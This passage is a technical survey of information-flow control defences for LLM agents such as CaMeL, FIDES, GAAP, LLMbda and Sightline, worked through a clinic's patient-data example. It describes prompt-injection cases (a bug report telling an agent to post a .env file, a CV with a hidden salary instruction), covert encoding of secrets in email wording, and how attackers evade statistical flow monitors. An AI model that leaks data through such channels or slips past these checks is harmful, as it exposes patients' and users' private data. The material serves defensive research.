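The agent now can't send the partner anything, even a thank-you note, because the conversation's label, like LIO's current label, only gets stricter. This is overtainting, where labels spread to so much data that they block permitted work. Systems that track labels in agents mostly try to avoid overtainting by keeping restricted data out of the conversation in which a model chooses actions.

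### Two models and an interpreter in CaMeL

One way to do this is the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model plans the work and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds code generation to this pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a modified version of Python. For the clinic's original request, it might write the same five lines as before, except that the second would use the quarantined model to check whether each free-text diagnosis means diabetes. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but they work like labels and, unlike TACIT's capabilities, don't grant permission to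 act.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy. The policy for `send_email` might require that the address came from the user and that the recipient is allowed to read the message. As with TACIT's second model, an instruction hidden in a diagnosis might make the count wrong, but it can't add a line to the program or change the address. The interpreter also tracks branch conditions, so it would block even a "Good morning" email if the branch it's in depends on a diagnosis.

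*SPA*, the defence for agents that reuse results between queries, argues that CaMeL's policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that the system's security then depends on each tool's policy being written correctly. Garby and colleagues add that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and they found ways for secrets to escape its tracking.

CaMeL also gives up some of the flexibility that motivated run-time tracking, because its privileged model has to write the program without seeing any results. To handle "send them the counts they want", the model could write a program that has the quarantined model classify the partner's email as one of a few expected requests, with a branch for each. The program would have no branch for any other request.

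### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the planning model keep choosing one step at a time. After each tool call, FIDES compares the labels in the result with the conversation's label. It shows the model any part that wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter. It stores every other part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`.

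The model can use that name as an argument to another tool. FIDES inserts the real value and its label before checking the policy. This allows a trusted call to have an untrusted argument. For example, the clinic could require a trusted recipient for every email but allow untrusted text in the body.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a variable contains. It can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the type of the answer, and constrained decoding, which limits the words a model can generate, forces the answer to have that type. FIDES records the type in the label, using an ordering based on how much information each type can carry:

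bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting untrusted free text. In the clinic, the quarantined model could read the partner's email and choose between "diabetes by region", "asthma by region" and "other". The planning model would read the choice and call the matching tool. Someone who tampered with the email could affect which option the agent followed, but couldn't give it a new address. This limit applies to each answer, so a plan with a hundred yes-or-no questions lets in up to a hundred bits of untrusted information.

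To release the counts, the clinic would still have to provide a counting tool that excludes minors, drops small groups and labels its result as readable by the partner. FIDES would then allow the email because the planning model has never read the table.

### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES gives a stronger guarantee for integrity than for confidentiality. Garby and colleagues report that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one agent loop with a fixed control structure but variable tools. The integrity guarantee relies on the conversation's label covering everything the planning model has read, so if a tool call is labeled trusted, changing the untrusted data would not have changed the model's decision to make it. A policy that accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers deliberately makes an exception.

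For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take one path that the agent can follow through its tool calls, and let *g* be the function that describes what those calls do to the stored data. Write d₁ ∼ d₂ when two states of the data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such path:

d₁ ∼ d₂   ⟹   g(d₁) ∼ g(d₂)

Both sides of the conclusion use the same *g*, so the definition does not cover what an observer could learn from the path the agent took. An agent that emails the partner "Good morning" only when a certain patient has diabetes violates noninterference. It still satisfies explicit secrecy, because the email's text is the same whatever the table contains. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic.

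Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property, explicit secrecy, because they consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents. It would in effect ban every publicly visible tool call after the agent had read anything secret. They point out that explicit secrecy has been a practical compromise in other systems, including TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones. The integrity policy also makes the gap harder to exploit, because an attacker who wants the agent to signal a diagnosis through its choice of actions first has to influence those choices. A model can still leak information this way by mistake, and FIDES would not catch it.

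### FIDES in Microsoft's software

Costa and colleagues work at Microsoft, which began releasing FIDES as an experimental feature in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a version for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its main example, an agent sorts bug reports for a public software project, and one report contains a hidden instruction to read `.env`, a settings file that holds the project's secrets, and post the contents as a comment.

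The report is labelled untrusted and public. Even if the model follows the instruction and opens the file, the file's private label makes the whole conversation private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. This defence doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. By default, the framework also hides the report's text from the main model.

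Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later article, extends the method to tools that run on other people's servers. Microsoft worked with GitHub so that GitHub's server can return labels with its results. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Treating all private content as trusted is a rough approximation, because a private repository can contain text pasted from outside. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can now use these labels if the user turns on an experimental setting, but it enforces policies for only some of GitHub's tools and for no other servers.

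The article also gives a good example of why some checks have to wait until run time. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has emailed Alex to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply's label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it. The agent's code could be identical in both cases, so an analyser given only the code would have to accept both or reject both.

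Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default, which favours convenience over safety. If the clinic forgot to label `read_table`, the framework would treat every diagnosis as public. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead.

### GAAP and permissions from the user

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that someone has written the policies in advance. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) drops both assumptions. It presents GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system for personal assistants that handle data such as passwords, passport numbers and private files. GAAP is designed for an attacker who can read everything the model reads, choose everything it writes and control some or all of the services it uses.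 It treats the model's provider as another outside party that needs permission to see data.

GAAP keeps a private data store in which every item has a name, such as "date of birth". The model sees the names but not the values. It writes a plan as a list of numbered instructions, each of which either calls a tool or branches on a comparison. For the clinic's original request, the plan might look like this in a simplified notation, where `REF:1` means the result of instruction 1:

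```
1  read_table("patients")
2  count_cases(REF:1, "diabetes")
3  access_data("partner_address")
4  send_mail(to=REF:3, subject="Cases", body=REF:2)
```

GAAP labels the result of instruction 1 `patients`, the name of the table. The counts from instruction 2 inherit that label by default. GAAP labels the result of instruction 3 `partner_address`, the name of the item in the store.

At instruction 4, GAAP must determine who would receive the data. A tool's published description rarely includes this, so GAAP relies on annotations, which are short files that anyone can write and check. The annotation for `send_mail` specifies that the `to` argument identifies the recipient. Without this annotation, GAAP would have to request the clinic's permission to share the table with everyone the mail server could reach.

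GAAP then checks its permissions database, where each entry combines a data item, an outside party and an answer of allow or deny. If it finds no entry for `patients` and the partner's address, it pauses and asks the user. It does the same for `partner_address`. The user can approve the disclosure once or let GAAP save the answer. In tests, saving answers cut the number of questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task.

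Remembering an "allow" here would be a mistake because the permission covers `patients` in any form, so a later plan could send the partner the whole table without the user being asked again. To avoid this, the clinic would have to annotate `count_cases` so that its result is labeled `regional_counts` instead of `patients`. The user could then safely approve regional counts for the partner, as long as `count_cases` excludes minors and small groups. The annotation declassifies the result, but GAAP cannot check whether the tool's output is safe to declassify.

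At the clinic, the questions also go to the wrong people. The user of a personal assistant normally owns the data, but the clinic's users are staff handling data that belongs to patients, whose policy is stricter than what a busy employee might approve. The clinic could fill the permissions database in advance from the patients' policy and stop staff from changing it.

### Data that comes back

Most systems lose track of data once it leaves, but GAAP records every disclosure in a log that persists across tasks. Suppose the partner replies to the clinic and quotes the counts, and a week later someone asks the agent to forward the reply to a journalist. When the agent reads the reply, GAAP searches the log for everything the agent has sent to the partner's address. It finds `regional_counts`, adds that label to the reply, and checks whether the journalist may have the counts.

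This rule assumes that a service might return anything it has ever received, which would soon put too many labels on everything. Annotations can narrow that assumption, for example by specifying that a food-ordering service may repeat the customer's order but never the password. The log misses anything people send outside GAAP, such as an email written by staff. GAAP would still label the reply as data from that source and ask before sharing it, but the question wouldn't include the counts.

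### Branches and new plans

GAAP handles implicit flows more strictly than FIDES. It has the whole plan before running it, so it can use static analysis to find the first instruction that every path reaches after a branch. Everything between the branch and that instruction gets the labels of the data in the condition. An email that depends on a diagnosis therefore needs permission to share the patient table, even if its text is "Good morning". If the user refuses, the plan continues and receives an error with the same labels, so the refusal itself doesn't leak information.

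A plan can also end by asking the model for another plan, which is how GAAP handles requests like "send them the counts they want". The first plan reads the partner's email and passes it to the model, if the user allows the model's provider to see it. Every tool call in the next plan has the email's label. The model can repeat this for as many rounds as it needs, although the labels accumulate.

GAAP guarantees only confidentiality. An injected instruction could still make the agent delete files or send the partner false numbers, as long as doing so discloses nothing new. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system such as CaMeL or FIDES to protect integrity too. GAAP also can't protect anything users type into their requests, so staff would have to avoid mentioning patients by name.

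### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

CaMeL and FIDES both build the separation between two models into their architecture. Garby and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary if programmers can control the conversation directly. Their language, LLMbda, is a version of the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. It has three commands for conversations:

- `@e` sends the value of `e` to the model as a prompt and returns the reply.
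- `fork e` runs `e` in a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the current conversation.

The clinic could use these commands to build its own quarantine. Leaving out the handling of errors, this function asks whether a free-text diagnosis means diabetes:

```
let isDiabetes = \text.
  fork (let _ = clear in
        @("Answer true or false: is this diabetes? " + text))
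```

Suppose the diagnosis has the label {untrusted, secret}. Sending it to the model gives the temporary conversation the same label, and the reply inherits that label. When `fork` ends, the agent returns to the original conversation, whose label is unchanged, and can continue planning there. The reply keeps its label wherever the program uses it.

A model's reply can also be code. LLMbda runs that code with the program-counter label set to the label of the conversation that produced the code, so the language needs no special rule for generated programs. If the model read a diagnosis before writing the code, everything the code computes is labeled secret.

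LLMbda also prevents programs from leaking information through the conversation. Suppose the conversation is public, and a program sends the model a message only if a patient has diabetes. The interpreter stops the program instead of changing the conversation's label to secret. If it changed the label, the conversation would be secret when the patient had diabetes and public otherwise, so the label would reveal the diagnosis.

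### The noninterference theorem for LLMbda

Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that agree on all public data, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that they lead to the public result *x*. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop on a policy violation. LLMbda guarantees that a third set of probabilities R exists with:

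P(x) ≤ R(x) and Q(x) ≤ R(x) for every x,  and  Σ R(x) ≤ 1

For example, suppose an agent sends the partner one of two emails, and the clinic compares its behaviour on two tables that differ in a single diagnosis:

| Table | Email A | Email B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

These probabilities meet the condition because R can be 0.5 for each email, which adds up to 1. The differences between the rows could come entirely from runs that failed to finish. If the second row were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, R would have to be at least 0.5 for email A and 0.7 for email B. Those add up to 1.2, so an agent with those probabilities would violate the property.

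If every run finishes, P and Q must be identical. Otherwise, half the sum of the differences between them is at most the average probability of getting no result. In the table, both quantities are 0.15. An agent that rarely gets stuck therefore leaks very little in a single run.

Garby and colleagues prove the theorem by defining a second way to run a program, which skips any part of the computation as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer. This version never uses the secrets, so it gives the same probabilities for both starting points. It also produces each public result at least as often as the real program does, so its probabilities can serve as R.

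The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run code, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it follows the rules in the theorem. The only assumption this requires about the model is that its replies to a given conversation follow a fixed probability distribution.

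### Exceptions and retries in LLMbda

Useful agents need exceptions, so LLMbda has a command called `endorse`, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that `endorse` can't weaken confidentiality, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The clinic also needs declassification, which lets secret diagnoses leave as public counts. Garby and colleagues note that the same construction covers this if the confidentiality and integrity labels are swapped. The theorem would then show that declassification can't weaken integrity, but it would no longer guarantee that the secrets are protected, so the clinic would still have to justify its counting rule separately.

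The theorem also affects how an agent can recover from errors. If a program fails on real patient data, the error message may contain information about the data, so sending it to the model taints the conversation. CaMeL repeats failed attempts from outside its interpreter and tries to censor the messages. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, first runs the program on an artificial copy of the world, where every tool response is safe to read, and runs it on real data only if the test succeeds. This seems practical for the clinic, which could invent a small patient table, although the invented rows might not include every odd spelling in the real one.

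### Tracking inside the database

Much of what the clinic's agent does is ordinary database work, and the database can enforce some rules itself. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, released a system for this in 2026 called Data Flow Control. One of its motivating examples is a rule that statistics may leave only if they combine data from a minimum number of people. A policy names a source table, a destination table and a condition that has to hold for each row of the result. Suppose the clinic's reports leave through a table called `outbox`. Its rule might look like this:

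```
SOURCE patients SINK outbox
CONSTRAINT min(patients.age) >= 18
       AND count(distinct patients.name) >= 20
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The condition applies to the patient records behind each row of the report. If the agent's query counted 41 cases in the north and 12 on the coast, the system would keep the first row and remove the second. The word `distinct` prevents a query from inflating a small region's count by repeating the same patient.

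Tracking which records contribute to each result can make a query a hundred times slower. Data Flow Control avoids this by rewriting the agent's query to check the policy's condition as it runs. In DAPLab's example, the check increased a query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11. Data Flow Control adds far less overhead than Picachv's monitor and works with any common database.

As an alternative, DAPLab tried asking a language model whether a query broke a tax rule. Two leading models were right at most half the time, and one of them rejected every query.

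The system checks only queries that go directly from the source table to the destination. An agent that copied the patient table into a temporary table and then reported from the copy would get around the rule. The system also doesn't follow data between tool calls. DAPLab is working on both problems. Until they are solved, the clinic would have to stop the agent from creating tables and make `outbox` its only way to send anything.

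### What to do after a blocked call

Blocking an action protects the data but may leave the agent unable to finish its work. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *APPA* that reading more data can never fix this, because a conversation's label only becomes stricter. If the clinic's agent can't email the partner because it has read the patient table, some other trusted step has to clear the block.

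APPA gives the agent a list of such steps instead of a bare refusal. An authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) can approve that exact call within limits the clinic set in advance. The approval doesn't change any labels, so the agent can't reuse it for another email. Alternatively, a registered function can turn the data into something safer, such as counts over groups of at least 20.

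The agent can also avoid the problem by opening a temporary branch of the conversation before it reads restricted data. The branch takes on the stricter label and can return only a value from a fixed list, while the main conversation stays unchanged. This resembles `fork` in LLMbda. An injected instruction in the branch could still make it return a false value from the list. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the operator to decide whether to trust the answer.

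APPA's first check uses the label the conversation would have after a call, which matters when one tool both reads and sends data. If the clinic had a tool that looked up the patient table and emailed it in one step, the conversation would be clean before the call, and a check on its current label would allow the email. APPA checks again when the tool returns, in case the result is more restricted than the tool's description stated. It also treats unlabelled data as unknown and blocks it at any sink that needs the missing label, which is safer than Agent Framework's default.

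Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no restricted release happens without a matching approval in the log, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. They state that this guarantee is not general noninterference. If an approver makes a poor decision, APPA will carry it out and record who made it.

### Plans that last for one query

*SPA* challenges the idea that an agent's program can't exist before the agent runs. Its planning model writes one complete plan for each query, and a checker traces the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, *SPA* stops without letting the model try again, because repeated attempts could let an attacker search for a plan that passes. PrivGuard instead returns the unmet requirements so that the analyst can fix the program.

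Labels still have to last from one query to the next. Suppose the clinic's agent reads an email on Monday containing a new address for the research partner, and on Tuesday someone asks it to send the counts to "the address we got yesterday". If the email was forged, Tuesday's request could send the counts to an attacker. *SPA* stores the address with its untrusted label and shows Tuesday's planning model only a description of it, such as "partner's address from Monday's email". The plan can refer to the address, but the checker will reject the plan if `send_email` requires a trusted recipient.

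The same strict check also blocks a genuine change of address. Someone at the clinic would have to confirm the new address with the partner and enter it as trusted data before the agent could use it. *SPA* reports that such checks rejected many legitimate plans in its tests.

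## Whether a guarantee survives a call to a language model

The clinic's five-line program never calls a language model, but a realistic version might. Suppose the staff member also wants a cover note to go with the counts, and the agent adds these lines:

```
examples = rows[:5]
note = ask_model("Write a cover note to " + partner_name
                 + " for these counts: " + str(report)
                 + ". Sample rows, to explain the format: " + str(examples))
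send_email(partner, note)
```

The partner is allowed to see its own name and the finished report, but not the five sample rows. The email is therefore safe only if the note reveals nothing about those five patients, which cannot be determined from the code.

### Why a model has no usable summary

Checkers use summaries of library functions that are derived from the functions' code. A language model has no comparable code to analyse, because the code that runs it mostly multiplies numbers and its behaviour depends on billions of learned weights. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any token (a word or piece of a word) in the input may influence any later token in the output. An exact analysis of dependence would therefore report that every output token depends on every input token.

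*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies this boundary between natural language (NL) and programming language (PL). The boundary is difficult to analyze partly because the model's internals are hidden. The model can also treat the same input very differently depending on the prompt, and its reply may be prose, structured data or code that the program then runs.

The sample rows could reach the partner in several forms. The note might include a patient's name, or paraphrase a record as "an older man on the coast with adult-onset diabetes". It might summarize all five rows by saying that the cases are severe. It could also encode a diagnosis, for example by opening with "Dear" if the first patient has diabetes and "Hello" otherwise. A search for names and diagnoses would catch only the quoted name.

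### The conservative answer and why it is sound

The basic agent described earlier gives each reply the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, meaning all the text it received. The proof that this is safe is short. Write *c* for the context, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ for the labels of its parts, and M(r | c) for the probability that the model gives the reply *r*. Suppose an observer may see the reply, so that

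ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ observer

The join is at least as restrictive as each label in it, so the observer may also see every part of the context. Two runs that agree on everything the observer may see must then give the model the same context:

c = c′   ⟹   M(r | c) = M(r | c′) for every r

The observer sees each possible reply with the same probability in both runs, so it learns nothing about the secrets. The program-counter label covers the remaining case, where a secret determines whether the program calls the model.

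This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so it holds even if the model paraphrases or encodes the data, or if an attacker has hijacked the model. Costa and colleagues call the rule sound but possibly "overly conservative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes label propagation through models as an open problem.

In the clinic, the cover note gets the label {identity, diagnosis}, and the checker blocks the email even if the model ignored the sample rows. Suppose the staff member keeps working with the agent anyway:

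| Request | What the model reads | What the task needs | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cover note | Partner's name, counts, five patient rows | Name and counts | {identity, diagnosis} |
| Translate it into French | The note | The note | {identity, diagnosis} |
| Suggest a date for a follow-up call | The French note, the staff calendar | The calendar | {identity, diagnosis} |
| Write a reminder for the billing desk | The date | The date | {identity, diagnosis} |

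After four requests, a date has the same label as a named patient's diagnosis, so the billing desk is not allowed to receive the date. Each step followed the rule correctly, but repeating it overtainted the date.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far labels spread when several agents share a task. Each agent permanently took on the strictest label it had encountered. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, and compared each arrangement of agents with an ideal one in which agents passed data directly to whoever needed it. The excess over the ideal grew as tasks used more tool calls.

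Better-connected arrangements lost less because fewer intermediaries handled the data. Using more agents also helped, but the connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design reduces the problem without removing it, so systems still need declassification. Their simulation used random task graphs and no language model, so it measures how labels spread but not how much useful work an agent would fail to finish.

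A simpler fix for the clinic's cover note is to leave out the sample rows. The context and the reply then contain only public data. Separating models or conversations applies the same idea more systematically, and works whenever someone can tell in advance which inputs the model needs.

### How often a model uses what it reads

If models used every input, the join would cause no false alarms at this step. Xu, Meng and colleagues collected evidence on this from 4,154 Python files on GitHub that call language models. For each value that a program inserts into a prompt, they had GPT-5.2 infer a plausible example from the surrounding code. They then generated the model's output, which gave 9,083 input-output pairs.

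They sorted the pairs with 24 labels along two dimensions. One is the form of the output: prose, structured data, or something executable such as a database query. The other is how much of the input survives:

| Level | What survives | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The exact words | The note quotes "T2DM, diagnosed 2019" |
| Semantic | The meaning, in other words | "Has had adult-onset diabetes for some years" |
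| Compressed | The main points | Two sentences about all five patients |
| Signal | A decision, score or category | "Yes", in reply to "Is this diabetes?" |
| Blocked or absent | Nothing visible | A standard greeting |

Two researchers independently labelled 200 pairs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-5.2 labelled all 9,083 pairs, and its labels agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.82. Only one pair fitted none of the specific labels.

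In 15.4% of the pairs, the labels included one for an input that the model ignored, could not use or would not use. The join is therefore correct for roughly six in seven inputs to a single call. An agent's context probably contains more unused material than these prompts, because it accumulates old tool results that no programmer chose to include.

The researchers then tested whether their labels help to find dangerous flows. They took 62 files containing a sink such as a database query or a shell command, and asked three reviewers whether an attacker who controlled a given input could influence what reached the sink. The reviewers found such a flow in 110 of 353 cases. F1 in the results below combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real flows found:

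| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Missed flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every input flows | 31.2% | 100% | 0.475 | 243 | 0 |
| Use the labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% | 0.512 | 204 | 2 |
| Ask a language model to judge from the code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 0.779 | 28 | 22 |
| Filter by label, then ask a model to trace the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 0.923 | 2 | 14 |

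The 0.923 score is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the boundary itself. The labels alone removed 39 of the 243 false alarms. A model removed most of the rest by checking whether the output could reach the sink through ordinary code, which conventional static analysis can also examine. That check also caused 12 of the 14 misses. The best combined method missed about one real flow in eight, and only the method that assumed every input flows missed none.

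Such a label also describes one recorded output, so it cannot certify a program before the program runs. The same researchers examined six prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Before the developers fixed the flaws, the model used the injected text to generate actions. After the fixes, it ignored the text in five cases and refused in the sixth. How an input affects the output can therefore change with the wording around the input, and also with the patient's record.

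### Estimating influence inside the model

The alternative to the join is to estimate which inputs influenced a reply and keep only their labels. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the messages that influenced a reply, then has the model write a new reply from those messages alone. The new reply can have a more permissive label and is about as useful as the first.

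Regenerating the reply prevents the model from quoting a record it no longer has. A narrower channel remains because the method read every message when it chose the subset. If one patient's diagnosis affects which other messages are kept, the new reply can still depend on that diagnosis through an implicit flow, in this case the choice of context.

Štorek and colleagues instead measure influence in bits of information. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, GIF, estimates how much the next output token Y reveals about a small random change U to the embeddings of one part of the prompt. This quantity is the mutual information I(U; Y). In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the agent's recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's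 hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their score does not underestimate the true flow, but the proof covers only small changes to one particular prompt. It does not cover replacing a patient's diagnosis of diabetes with a different one, because that is not a small change.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, show why this matters. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability that depends on a single number *u* in its input:

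Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u))

The model is almost certain to answer "yes" at u = 1 and "no" at u = −1, so the input determines the answer. But the slope at u = 1 is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a method based on small changes would find almost no influence there. A confident reply to "Is T2DM diabetes?" follows the same pattern. Such confidence is common. In about one output in five, the open model Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to alternatives.

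Deleting an input and checking whether the reply changes avoids this problem but can fail when two inputs contain the same information. If a diagnosis appears in both the patient table and a referral letter, deleting either copy may not change the reply, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither copy affected it.

Sightline, the researchers' own tool, analyzes attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions in its text. The researchers prove that, in standard models, a small change in an input can affect the output only through attention. However, they also prove that an input can have a decisive influence even when its attention signal is faint, so no threshold on attention can guarantee safety. Sightline is therefore trained on labelled examples to recognize the attention patterns that indicate real use, and it sets its cut-off statistically.

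Suppose the clinic has 999 groups of past model calls and draws one real flow from each. To miss at most 1% of flows, it sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score. If a new flow comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the cut-off is at most 10 in 1,000.

With this setting, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows in code it had never seen and removed 44–66% of the join's false flows, depending on the model. It took at most a fifth of a second per call. It can analyse a commercial model whose internals are hidden by having an open model read the same prompt and reply. In a test on an agent from AgentDojo, with a looser limit of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked untrusted influence on consequential actions stopped all 34 attack calls.

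### Tracing influence through an agent's log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs flows from the log of an agent's run, including the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning and anything it saved to memory. NeuroTaint then builds a graph connecting each source to the later actions it might have influenced. It needs no access to any model's internals.

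When the agent reaches a sink, NeuroTaint looks for traces of each connected source, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It adds a unique random marker to text from a source and checks whether the marker reappears in the sink.
2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meanings using embeddings, which can catch a paraphrase.
4. It repeats that comparison on small pieces of the source, in case one sentence of a long page matters.

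If all four find nothing, a language model reads a version of the log with the source replaced by neutral text, and judges whether the agent would still have taken the same action. This last test targets implicit flows. If a diagnosis caused the clinic's agent to send a plain "Good morning", the email would share no words or meaning with the diagnosis, but the model might still judge that the agent would not have sent it without the diagnosis.

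Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of which contain a real flow. NeuroTaint reached a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928, while FIDES reached an F1 of 0.522. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows, ten of them mainly because repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source. It raised 16 false alarms, mostly where the output covered the same topic as the source but didn't depend on it.

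The comparison with FIDES needs some care because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, whereas FIDES aims to block unsafe actions. On InjecAgent, an existing test of unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost identically. The main experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model, as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, at least partly because the stronger model avoided some attacks before they reached a sink.

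NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, so it can show the clinic that a diagnosis probably reached the partner but cannot stop the email. It is useful for investigating an incident or finding a badly designed prompt, but it does not replace a check at the sink.

### Why a good average does not bind an attacker

These error rates are averages over examples that researchers collected, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. If a method misses 1% of flows, an attacker can look for the kind of input it misses and use it every time. Even an attacker who doesn't know what the method misses can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of being missed, and have a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

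Sightline's statistical guarantee explicitly requires new calls to resemble those used for calibration. A prompt written to evade the tool breaks that condition, and Sightline's proofs show that a decisive input with a faint signal is mathematically possible. Tests on 11,746 real flows through Qwen3-8B found no such input, which is reassuring about ordinary use but not about deliberate evasion. NeuroTaint's threat model leaves out some ways of hiding messages in text, such as substituting look-alike letters.

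Experience with other defences suggests that leakage can be much higher under attacks the designers did not consider. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tested a prompt-based privacy defence that leaked 1.9–3.0% of sensitive items under the attacks its designers had considered and 43.8–75.6% under new ones.

Influence estimates are still useful against mistakes. The clinic could use them to decide which blocked emails a person should review first, or to find out that its prompts routinely include patient rows the model doesn't need. If it let an estimate lower a label automatically, it would be replacing a proof with a statistical inference that an attacker could influence through prompt injection.

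### What the conservative answer assumes

The proof for the join uses the expression M(r | c), which assumes that the reply depends only on the context and chance. The noninterference theorem that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda relies on the same assumption. Real services can violate it by remembering earlier calls or training on them. They can also disclose the prompt itself, which a label on the reply does not prevent.

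If the model runs on another company's computers, the diagnoses leave the clinic as soon as the program calls `ask_model`. A checker therefore has to treat the call as a sink, with its own label for what the provider may receive. The patients' policy names clinic staff and a research partner but no model provider, so on a strict reading the call violates the policy. No analysis of the clinic's code can check how long the provider keeps the prompt or who can read it there, because both depend on the provider's contract and conduct.

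The clinic can avoid the issue by using a model on its own computers, as TACIT recommends for classified data, or by keeping private values out of prompts, as GAAP does. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "Given my age, am I eligible to vote in the United States?" without stating their age. Keeping values out of prompts works when ordinary code can do the comparison, but not for a free-text diagnosis that only a model can interpret.

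### Memory across sessions

Many agents save notes and retrieve them in later conversations. Suppose the clinic's agent reads the table on Monday and saves a note that most of the coastal cases belong to one family. On Thursday, somebody asks it to write a paragraph about the coast for the clinic's newsletter, and the harness adds the note to the prompt. If the note has lost its label, the checker will treat the new conversation as public and allow the newsletter to reveal the family's illness.

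Here the model still depends only on its context, but the label no longer describes what the context contains. The remedy, as in *SPA*, is to store each note with its label. NeuroTaint does this for its audits, and GAAP's disclosure log addresses the related case of data returning from an outside service. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that reconstructing such flows is hard even with stored labels. On Mem0, a memory system for agents, NeuroTaint missed three of the ten real flows, its lowest recall on any framework.

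Stored labels also help only if the clinic controls the memory. A provider might keep its own memory of a customer's conversations and add parts of it to later prompts. The program would then have labels for only part of the context, and their join could be too low. The clinic would have to turn that feature off or treat every reply as if it depended on everything the clinic had ever sent to the provider.

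### Training on the clinic's data

A provider that trains its next model on customers' prompts creates a flow that no label on a conversation can record. Let W be the weights after training on the clinic's real table, and W′ the weights after training on a table with one different diagnosis. Somebody with no connection to the clinic later sends both models the same public question *c*. Noninterference requires

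M_W(r | c) = M_W′(r | c) for every r

An information-flow guarantee may not survive a call to a language model, because training may have changed the model's weights in response to restricted data, such as a diagnosis. *VaultGemma* (2025) explains that a model does not contain a copy of its training data but may memorise enough to generate parts of it in certain cases.

Consistent labelling would treat the model's weights as an input and give every reply the join of the context's label and the training data's label. If the model was trained on many customers' records, almost every reply would then be too restricted to use. The practical alternatives are to keep protected data out of training or to limit how much the weights can reveal about it.

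Differential privacy provides such a limit. A randomised training procedure A satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

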